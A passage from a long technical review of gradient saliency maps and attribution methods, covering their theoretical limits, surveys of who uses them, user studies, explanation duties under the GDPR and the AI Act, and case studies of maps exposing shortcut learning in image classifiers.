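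The gradient can also be correct at a point but misleading about larger changes to the input. The function *x* + 0.01 × sin(1000*x*) never differs from *x* by more than 0.01, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11 and is negative at about 47% of points. If *x* is a pixel's brightness, Integrated Gradients would be a better way to find out whether white scores higher than black. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* describes both methods and six others as approximations to the model that differ only in the neighbourhood they cover and how they measure error. The reader should therefore decide how large a change matters before choosing a method.

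### What a reader has to know already

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a result that covers the plain gradient too. They ask whether an explanation tells people anything about a model beyond its prediction, and define this in three steps:

1. Start with all the functions that the model could be, given what people already know about it.
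2. Keep those that make the same prediction for this input.
3. Of these, keep those that also have the same explanation.

An explanation is informative if the third set is less complex than the second. Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit labels of +1 and −1 assigned to data points by coin toss.

If people know the model is linear, the prediction and the gradient together identify it completely, so the gradient is informative. If they know only that it is differentiable, the gradient isn't informative. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and changes it only in a tiny area around the input to give it the required gradient. Its values at the labelled points stay the same, so knowing the gradient doesn't narrow down how the model behaves elsewhere. Although SHAP uses scores from a much larger part of the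 data, it is informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited.

The gradient becomes informative again if its size and rate of change have known limits. Or the developer can supply a guarantee with the map that, within a distance *r* of the input, the gradient changes by at most δ per unit of distance. A feature with gradient *s* then keeps its sign out to a distance of *s*/δ, as long as that is less than *r*. Someone has to establish this guarantee for the actual network, and getting stable maps from a few noisy copies of an image doesn't establish it for every image nearby.

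"Informative" is also a weak requirement, met by any fall in complexity, however small. The result holds for any limits on the gradient, even limits so loose that the neighbourhood is useless in practice. However, trained networks aren't arbitrary differentiable functions, so the negative result shows what people can't conclude without knowing more about the network, but not how often such conclusions would be wrong. Günther and colleagues set out their results for tabular data and leave images to future work. They also expect that Integrated Gradients might behave differently from the plain gradient. They conjecture more broadly that a function with useful local explanations for every input must already be simple.

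Some models have a constraint that rules out the theorem's counterexample. For example, a lender may require that each additional late payment can only worsen an applicant's score. In such a monotonic model, a feature can't first raise the score and then lower it, so *g* is impossible. But the lender already knew the direction of the effect, so the map adds only its size.

The size of an attribution can also mislead. Suppose a model's score is *x*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which rises with both features, and the baseline is 0. Integrated Gradients attributes *x*₁*x*₂²/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² to the first feature. If *x*₂ stays at 1 and *x*₁ rises from 1 to 3, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the first feature's attribution falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Someone comparing two applicants' explanations could conclude that the feature matters less for the applicant with the higher value. *Can I Trust the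 Explanations?* (2023) shows that Baseline Shapley, a form of SHAP with a single baseline, avoids this problem. In this example, its attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

### From the model to the world

A correct conclusion about a model may not hold for the disease or object that the model detects. Suppressor variables are features that are unrelated to the label but help a model cancel noise, like the 12 uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists methods that give weight to these variables, including gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The weight correctly describes the model, but a doctor who took the highlighted feature for a sign of disease would be wrong.

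*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns features that carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do. One network may rely on the left pixel of a pair and an equally accurate one on the right, so faithful maps of the two networks will rank the pixels differently. The paper's remedy is to combine attributions from several models. The combined map shows more consistently which features are useful for the task, but a hospital that wants to know which features its own network used still needs that network's map.

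### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. The lender might ask whether one more account would raise this applicant's score. Running the model with ten accounts and again with eleven answers this for both *f* and *g*. For an X-ray, a developer could ask whether covering the metal token lowers the pneumonia probability by more than 5 percentage points. Occlusion performs much the same calculation, but here the developer chooses what to change and how large an effect matters before looking at the result.

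Questions about a whole neighbourhood take more model runs to answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for repeated queries, but it requires about 20,000 runs for 10 features, compared with the 20 to 300 steps of a typical Integrated Gradients map. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, so in practice a developer has to group the pixels into regions or ask about only a few changes.

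A developer can also settle for a weaker guarantee. If 299 randomly chosen changes of a certain kind all leave the prediction the same, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of such changes would alter it. This holds however complicated the network is, but a rare change could still alter the prediction, and the guarantee covers only the kind of change sampled. As in a deletion test, the result also depends on what replaces the token, so the replacement should look like an ordinary part of an X-ray.

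Outsiders often can't choose their own queries, or have to trust the explanations a company gives them. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor or group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. Günther and colleagues, who include Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, conclude that such auditing is hard. They doubt that local explanations in their present form could satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

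## Who uses saliency maps, and why mostly developers?

Outsiders can rarely query a model or see its saliency maps. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations. They found that the main readers of explanations were machine learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to check a model before release. Here, "developers" includes these people and anyone else who trains, tests or audits a model.

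### What companies did with explanations

Fiddler Labs, a company that sells tools for monitoring and explaining models, led the first set of interviews. It spoke to about twenty data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. (Ankur Taly, one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, worked at Fiddler Labs and is one of the paper's authors.) The data scientists hoped that explanations would help them:

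- find out why a model did badly on certain inputs
- notice when incoming data had drifted away from the training data
- get a model through an internal audit
- give reasons to customers

Only the last of these involves people outside the company. The answers also describe hopes rather than experience, and one of the questions was whether explainability would help, which encourages people to say yes.

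The second set of interviews is better evidence, because it asked what organisations had actually done. It covered about thirty people from some twenty organisations. Around a third were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. The most common technique by far was feature importance, a wider name for attribution methods that includes saliency maps. Within it, the most common type was Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. The paper lists eight uses:

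| Field | Purpose of the model | Technique | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature importance | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature importance | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature importance | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature importance | Machine learning engineers |
| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature importance | Machine learning engineers |
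| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature importance | Quality assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactual explanations | Machine learning engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Adversarial perturbation | Quality assurance engineers |

(A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that makes the model err.)

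Developers are the audience in five of the eight cases. The other three are for domain experts, who know the subject of the decision but not machine learning. None are for lay users, who know neither. Among the six cases that use feature importance, developers and domain experts are the audience in three each, so the developers' lead is less clear for attribution methods than for explanations in general. The eight cases are a selection, so these fractions don't measure how common each audience is.

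Several of the organisations used gradients. Engineers at one, which the paper calls Organization B, used variants of gradient methods to check whether a smile detector for videos of people driving relied on the driver's mouth. On very small datasets, they could work out why the network detected smiles that weren't there. They could not do this for 100 million frames, because averaging heatmaps pixel by pixel is meaningless when the face moves. The drivers never saw the maps. Organization E looked for the smallest edit that would flip a post's label, and used the gradient for each word to decide which words to change first, which doesn't require anyone to look at a map. Organization A applied Integrated Gradients to text to show content moderators which word contributed most to a review being flagged.

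Bhatt and colleagues define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, so the loan officers and content moderators are end users too. The finding that explanations do not reach end users is therefore about people like the borrower and the driver. The borrower is a partial exception. Customer support staff at Organization A's clients can use the explanations to tell a borrower what went into a decision, although the borrower does not see the explanations.

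### Why explanations stay inside the company

Organisations generally treated domain experts' judgement as correct, and explanations often conflicted with it. Some had experts review each explanation before users saw it. Some of the conflicts arose because models had learned spurious correlations. Organization B's detector for raised cheeks, for example, relied on the mouth because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who sees this in a map can try to fix it, but a customer would only learn that the product is faulty.

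Expert review does not solve this problem for the customer. A company that releases only the explanations its experts agree with selects for plausibility, and it would hold back the maps that show the model using a shortcut.

Speed was another obstacle to showing explanations to users, though mostly for techniques other than gradient maps. An insurer wanted to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the computation took too long. The answers were also often unhelpful because the same few unusual drivers were influential for everyone. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass, so speed is no reason to withhold it.

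Three organisations worried that explanations could reveal the model or its training data. This concern matters more for gradients, because a single raw gradient would reveal all the weights of a linear model. Each map from a deep network reveals much less, but a competitor could collect many.

Bhatt and colleagues also found that organisations had no clear way of deciding what an explanation was for. One research scientist said management had strongly promoted explainability, and in some places it had become a formality. The paper recommends that a company first identify the audience, then ask what they need in order to understand, trust or contest a prediction, and finally ask what they will do with the explanation. An engineer may use it to change the model, whereas a borrower may want to appeal.

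The last reason is that the small change a gradient describes may be impossible in practice. For example, a borrower whose score is very sensitive to age cannot become slightly younger. The sensitivity can still be useful to engineers, because an unexpectedly large value may mean the model is unstable.

### Has the pattern held since 2020?

The interviews are old, and most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in AI. Its members are unlikely to be typical of companies that use machine learning. Shapley values were the most common method, so the interviews are better evidence about explanations for tables of customer data than about heatmaps over images. The Partnership on AI concludes that explanation methods currently serve best as an internal resource for engineers and developers, but this is a judgement about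 who benefits from the methods, and the interviews are mainly evidence of who uses them.

More recent surveys find a more mixed audience. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 people who had used post hoc explanation methods in a recent project, 71% of them with attribution methods. Respondents could name more than one intended audience:

| Intended audience | Share of respondents |
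|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers and practitioners | 62% |
| Domain experts | 50% |
| Non-experts | 29% |

Developers are still the largest group, but not by much. About as many respondents wanted to increase trust (59%) as to debug or improve a model (53%).

However, the survey is weak evidence that lay people now see more explanations than they did in 2020. Of the respondents, 71% worked at universities and only 18% in industry. The question was about the intended audience, and a researcher can intend an explanation for patients without ever showing it to one. Only 12% had evaluated their explanations with a user study, and 44% said they had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

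For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work with language models, most of them in industry, between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP, seven had used LIME, and six had used gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. They often wanted explanations to show other people, not only to understand the models themselves. In the paper's grouping, 13 of the 15 wanted to justify a model's outputs, usually to win the trust of users or clients, and only six wanted to control or improve the model. One data scientist described medical clients who were afraid of models that came without explanations.

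Developers may therefore run nearly all of these methods, but often for someone else's benefit, and this does not seem to work very well. Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. One difficulty interviewees described was that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client. Conversely, an engineer who gets an explanation for a model of medical texts may not know enough medicine to interpret it.

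*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites an earlier study for the claim that engineers use explainability tools mainly for debugging. It does not independently confirm that claim.

These studies support a weaker version of the 2020 finding. Developers still operate the tools and are the most common audience, but many also have domain experts or clients in mind. None of the later surveys counts what companies show to the people their models affect, and none focuses on gradient maps of images.

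Researchers rarely test explanation methods with users, which probably helps to keep saliency maps among developers. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 recent papers on explainability from three large machine learning conferences. In 77% the main contribution was a new method, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. (The model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of the 25 they checked by hand.) An engineer who adopts a method from one of these papers will usually find some evidence about the method and the network, but none about how a customer would interpret the result.

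### What happens when other people get the maps

Companies' reluctance would be a pity if lay people could learn a lot from saliency maps. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether the maps help people predict what a network will do in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They showed 64 participants a photograph and asked whether the network would detect a cat or, in other rounds, a horse. To prepare, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results: six where it had correctly detected the animal, three where it had missed it and three where it had detected one that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each example.

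Participants with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1% (p = 0.045). Each person judged 14 photographs, so the maps added slightly less than one correct answer per person. The maps did not make participants more confident.

The result looks worse when compared with answering "yes" for every photograph. That would have been right 71% of the time, because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, counting false alarms. Participants could not know this proportion, but they could have roughly estimated it from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of those 12. Both groups expected the network to be right much more often than it was. When it was wrong, they predicted its output correctly less than half the time.

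The maps did change what participants noticed. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked which features the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of the features named by participants with maps were things that a map can mark, such as legs, ears or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% for participants without maps. Those without maps more often named general properties such as colour and background. A map can't show that a photograph is too dark or has too little contrast, because these properties don't belong to particular pixels, yet they can affect the prediction. Participants with maps may therefore have overlooked them. The percentages don't prove this, because naming more body parts lowers the share of everything else even if people still think about the lighting.

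This experiment only approximately tests how lay users perform with gradient maps. Participants needed a technical background, and the maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network using its own rules rather than the plain gradient. People without a technical background might do worse.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to a lay user's situation. Nearly 1,000 people took part, in tasks designed for people with little knowledge of machine learning. The study covered Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, one of which also produces heatmaps. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were in it. They found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing.

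In another task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds. Accuracy in this kind of task was as low as 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations contained some information, but far too little for people to catch a model's mistakes reliably. Williamson and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for competing classes often overlap heavily, which may partly explain why those maps helped so little.

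Participants nevertheless liked the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. If they chose models this way in practice, they would accept more errors in exchange for explanations that do little to help them recognise those errors.

### When the maps helped

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, got more encouraging results in some situations. In experiments with 1,150 participants, they gave people the same job each time, which was to learn to predict a network's answers, but varied the reason why this was difficult. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, summarises the outcomes:

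| What participants had to understand | Did saliency maps help? |
|---|---|
| That the network relied on a bias in the data | Yes |
| How the network told two very similar kinds of leaf apart | Yes |
| Why the network confused two similar species of fox | No |

In the first two situations, someone who learns which part of the image the network uses, such as the background or one part of the leaf, can predict what it will do next. With the foxes, knowing this did not help, because the network used similar parts whether it was right or wrong. Colin and colleagues also tried heatmaps that were made without the network and marked eye-catching parts of the image. Participants did worse with these than with no maps, which is good evidence that the real maps helped by giving information about the network.

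Müller's review covers 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who had none. Benefits appeared in 55% of the 47, no effect in 70% and harm in 30%. These add up to more than 100% because one study can report several results. The percentages do not show how large the effects were, and the review includes studies with small samples or no statistical tests. The 55% can also overstate the benefits, because it includes studies with one benefit among many null results.

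The type of task explains the mixed results better than the quality of the maps does. Maps helped most consistently when people had to find a bug or bias in a model. They rarely helped people classify images, whether of everyday objects or of birds that only specialists could name. Several studies found that maps made people agree with the model more often without making them more accurate. In one, maps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

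One exception is teaching people to distinguish similar categories. In two publications, people who learned with saliency maps as feedback afterwards classified new images more accurately. A map can direct a beginner's attention to the part of the image that matters. But a correct highlight from a human expert might do the same, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the map explains the network.

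Müller also reports that maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended maps, combinations or other kinds of explanation. Adding examples or named concepts, which show what the network has detected as well as where, improved on the plain map in every comparison. Lay users might therefore gain more from a different kind of explanation than from a better heatmap.

At least 62% of the 68 studies used lay participants, while only 6% (four studies) used AI experts. Researchers have therefore done the least testing on the main users of saliency maps. Much of the evidence on finding bugs also comes from lay people doing a developer's task, and the maps often helped them. In a simple image classification task, AI experts gained no more from the maps than lay people did. In a realistic bug-finding task, AI experts relied on the maps more than less experienced participants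 did. Expertise does matter somewhat, but two studies are too few to tell how much. The main difference between the groups seems to be the question each needs to answer.

### What a developer has besides the map

Suppose a heatmap for a pneumonia prediction highlights the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. A patient who sees it can be suspicious, but can't do much else. A developer can make maps for another thousand X-rays and check whether the token is highlighted in most of them or only in this one. The developer also has the correct diagnoses, and can look separately at the X-rays the network got wrong. This is useful because maps help people judge a model mainly when its prediction is incorrect, according to Müller's review. A patient generally doesn't know whether the prediction is correct, and may be looking at the map to find out.

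A weak signal is also more useful when there are many cases. If each map independently pointed to the right conclusion 60% of the time, the majority of 101 maps would do so about 98% of the time. But real maps are not independent. If a method draws edges regardless of what the network has learned, as guided backpropagation nearly does, it will draw them in all 101 maps, and the developer will become more certain of a mistake. Heatmaps are also hard to combine, as Organization B found, so someone still has to look through them and decide what they have in common.

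Developers' greatest advantage is that they don't need the map to be right. A map can be useful to them even if it only suggests what to test, because the tests provide the evidence. With access to the model, a developer can cover the token and run the network again, try another method, or train a new network on images without tokens. If the map's suggestion is wrong, the developer has lost perhaps an afternoon's work.

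The patient has to treat the same map as the evidence itself. The patient usually sees a single image, made with a class, layer, baseline and colour scale that somebody else chose, and cannot check whether other choices would have given a different picture. A patient who can only submit images and read the results also cannot produce their own gradient map.

Domain experts fall in between. A loan officer cannot rerun the model with different weights, but sees many applications, knows what normally matters and can overrule the output. A map's value to such users depends on whether they know enough to recognize a wrong prediction. There is separate evidence on this for clinicians.

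Some of the developer's advantages could be passed on to lay people. A lender could give applicants a form in which they change their income or number of accounts and see the new score. Applicants could then test a suspicion without knowing any machine learning, although the lender might worry about its trade secrets and about applicants learning to game the model. This is harder with images, because a lay person would not know, for example, what a realistic change to an X-ray looks like.

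### Could a heatmap meet a legal duty to explain?

European law gives companies a reason to explain decisions to lay people even if only developers find the explanations useful. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require organisations that make automated decisions about people to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to explain the significance and expected consequences for them. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems and seriously affect them. Whoever used the system must explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so people may not be able to use the right yet.

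So far the law seems to have had little effect on how people use explanation methods. Only three of the 34 respondents surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues named regulatory compliance as a goal. Practitioners told Dhaini and colleagues that they struggled to work out what the AI Act and similar rules require, and asked for precise specifications. Bhatt and colleagues found the strongest regulatory pressure in finance, where the rules required companies to audit their models internally. Those audits give risk analysts and lawyers a reason to read explanations, but don't bring them to customers.

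A heatmap by itself probably wouldn't be enough for either law. It marks places in the input, which is only part of the "logic involved", and it doesn't describe consequences. Many of the relevant decisions, such as those about credit or jobs, use tables of data rather than images, so the equivalent of a heatmap would be a list of attributions.

Organization A's clients can already turn such a list into a sentence for customers, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customers can easily misunderstand this. For example, if age has an attribution of 0.55, income 0.20 and the length of the credit history −0.25, together they move the score by 0.50. The percentage is 0.55 divided by the sum of the absolute values, 1.00, yet age alone moved the score by more than the whole net change. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also shows that the customer cannot conclude that the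 lender would have decided differently about a younger person.

The sentence could still help a customer contest the decision. A nonzero attribution shows that the score depends on age for at least some inputs, which may be a reason to complain, but an attribution of zero would not prove that the score is independent of age. The lender also chooses the method and the baseline, and may prefer a combination that makes the model look harmless.

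Counterfactual explanations come closer to what a rejected applicant needs. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that the lender would have granted the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Organisations were interested in them because end users find them easy to understand. However, many changes could reverse a decision, and some are impossible for the applicant to make. Anyone with access to the model can verify a counterfactual by running the model on the changed application, and an auditor could check a sample of them. There is no such direct check for a heatmap. A company might attach a heatmap to show which part of an image its system responded to, but it would still have to state in words what the system contributed to the decision and what would have changed the outcome.

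## Do saliency maps help developers find faults?

Saliency maps have helped developers find real faults. In the best-documented cases, researchers suspected a fault after looking at a map, then confirmed it by changing the images. These successes don't show how often maps miss a fault, so other researchers have planted faults and checked whether the maps reveal them.

### Horses, aeroplanes and COVID-19

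*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of everyday objects and animals. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the statistics of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses well. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also works on classifiers that aren't neural networks, produced a heatmap for each. The neural network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where the photograph had a source tag. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

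Lapuschkin's group then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier relied on the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable. The case is often cited in support of saliency maps in general, but the map was not a gradient map and the faulty classifier was not a neural network.

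The neural network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it with a program that groups similar heatmaps. One group of aeroplane maps marked the borders of the picture, where software had added padding to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Grouping probably worked well because tags and padding appear in much the same places in each picture. A shortcut that appears in different places would be harder to group.

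DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used Expected Gradients, a true gradient method that averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. They trained networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors, with positive X-rays from one collection and negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label. On X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half their predictive performance.

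The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also frequently marked the letters that show which side of the patient is which, as well as the image edges and the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested two of these suspicions:

- They swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one.
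- They moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tend to appear in the positive collection. The odds rose by a factor of about 700.

An unnatural-looking patch can change the score by itself, as in deletion tests, so for comparison they repeated each change with 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

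The drop in performance at other hospitals revealed the problem before the maps did. Averaging the X-rays in each collection also made the different letters visible, without any network. The maps helped connect these differences to particular predictions. They may be more valuable for shortcuts that work at several hospitals, such as the patient's position, because testing at a new hospital would not expose those. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation methods should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because it doesn't show what a developer relying on the maps would have missed.

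### Planting the fault

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault and compared maps from about 15 methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the predicted breeds and the maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Each tester's maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

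| Planted fault | Effect on the maps | Median rating (gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4, 4, 3 |
| Background predicts the label | They mark the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | Almost none | 1, 2, 1 |
| Scrambled weights | Depends on the method | Testers rejected the model |
| Images unlike the training data | Often hard to see | Testers rejected the model |

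To create the background fault, Adebayo's group trained a network on images that put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the shortcut, labeling 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them. The researchers used SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure of similarity, to compare each saliency map with two ideal maps. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against an ideal map that marks the whole background evenly, but VarGrad scored only 0.075. Scores ran from 0.78 to 0.98 against an ideal map that weights the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, and VarGrad scored highest. The second comparison is generous, because an edge detector could also score well by outlining the same bamboo in both maps.

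One study flipped 10% of the labels in the training data, then compared saliency maps of the same picture from two networks, one trained with the right label for that picture and one with the wrong label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the saliency method. Such high similarity is not surprising, since a network that learns to label a picture of a bird as a dog may still base that label on the bird.

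A saliency map for an unfamiliar kind of image can also mislead by resembling the map from a network trained on that kind of image. For a picture of clothing, the plain gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits and one trained on clothing looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70. But the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001, so the maps had almost no agreement about which pixels matter most.

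Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions rather than the maps. That is clearly true for wrong labels, scrambled weights and unfamiliar breeds, where testers could see that the network was misnaming dogs. But a network that uses the background shortcut can still name the dog correctly. In that case, most testers said that the map did not highlight what they expected, and the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with two of the three methods. The maps therefore seem to have helped, though not enough for testers to reject the model consistently. Every tester saw maps, so the study can't show how people would have done without them. Most people would also find a wrong diagnosis harder to notice than a wrong breed.

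*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the test with a known shortcut and also found that methods differ in how well they expose it.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when developers don't know what to look for, as the researchers in the 2020 study did. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

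They first checked that each network used its signal. They took images that the network had not assigned to the class, added the signal and counted how many switched to that class. A network counted as relying on the signal if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

The next table shows how closely maps of tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag. A useful method would score high if the network uses the tag and low if it doesn't.

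| Method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, but they marked it almost as strongly when the network did not. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked the tag more strongly when the network did not use it. The ideal map is dark nearly everywhere, which may raise all the scores, but this doesn't explain why the scores are so similar for networks that use the tag and networks that don't. A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. The blurred background was even harder to detect, and none of the methods reliably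 revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

Adebayo's group also compared maps of untagged images, to imitate a developer who never examines a tagged one. For hands, the maps from the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39, or 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that the maps give no warning of the shortcut. That is plausible, since an untagged image has no tag to highlight, but the similarity scores alone don't prove it. Low scores show that the maps differ, but noisy gradient maps might differ as much between two normal networks.

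How realistic this situation is depends on how common the shortcut is. If a fifth of the horse photographs have the tag, someone who looks at 20 random ones has about a 99% chance of seeing it. If only one in 500 has the tag, the chance is 4%.

In a second experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Some saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw no explanation. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names in advance. (A fourth group saw the most influential training images, which did not lead people to reject the faulty model either.) These are the median ratings for the model with the shortcut:

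| Explanation | Not warned about shortcuts | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad lowered the rating by one point, to the middle of the scale, and a warning did not lower it further. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise developers to use maps to check whether a model relies on a visible shortcut they already suspect, using images that contain the shortcut and maps for the class it predicts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may detect shortcuts that nobody named in advance.

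### How engineers work with maps

Engineers who use saliency maps at work describe similar difficulties. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five of them for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their projects ranged from detecting fake receipts to aligning faces. The engineers used maps mainly to judge whether a network would work on images unlike those in the test set. One also used them to learn why one network design performed better than another on a particular task.

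They found the work slow. One engineer wanted to check every map but usually checked only those for misclassified images, or fewer. Another, whose classifier had over 4,000 classes, looked at a few major ones. Concentrating on mistakes is a poor way to find shortcuts like the horse classifier's reliance on tags, because a shortcut produces correct answers as long as the test images come from the same source as the training images.

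The engineers also couldn't tell whether an odd map was noise or part of a pattern. One said that showing good and bad examples was often cherry-picking. They could not always fix even a clear fault. One engineer had seen "totally unreasonable" maps for his network's mistakes and still did not know what to change. Another had added training images for the class that failed, with disappointing results.

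### Training with a corrected map

Sun's group built a tool, DeepFuse, to make such repairs easier. It computes Grad-CAM maps, uses an object detector to identify what each map highlights, and groups the images by those objects. For a network that distinguishes men from women, a developer might mark "person" as relevant and "bicycle" as irrelevant. The tool then suggests which maps are unreasonable and where each should have been bright, and the developer corrects the suggestions. DeepFuse then trains the network further to reduce both the usual prediction error and an attention loss, which grows as the map differs more from the corrected region.

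To test it, the researchers put a green star in the corner of a third of the training pictures of men. In the validation and test pictures, they put stars only on women. Twelve developers then used DeepFuse to correct the network's maps, which took them about 25 minutes on average. These are the results on the test pictures:

| Network | Accuracy | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 47.6% | 51.8% |
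| Further training without the attention loss | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Further training with it (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Ordinary further training accounts for 31 of the 35 percentage points gained, and the corrected maps for about four. The reported significance test counts the single network trained the ordinary way as 12 results, so it doesn't show how much that network's accuracy would vary if the researchers trained it again.

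Results on the test pictures also don't show what the networks learned. If the further training used the validation pictures, where only women had stars, a network could have learned that a star means "woman", and this new shortcut would also work on the test pictures. The improvement in the maps doesn't settle the question, because the networks were trained directly to produce better maps. Adding stars to equal numbers of men and women would have been a better test.

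All 12 developers recognised the effect of the stars. But Sun and colleagues had introduced them to this kind of bias beforehand, and the star was visible in half of the pictures. These are the conditions in which saliency maps work best.

### The same calculation inside language models

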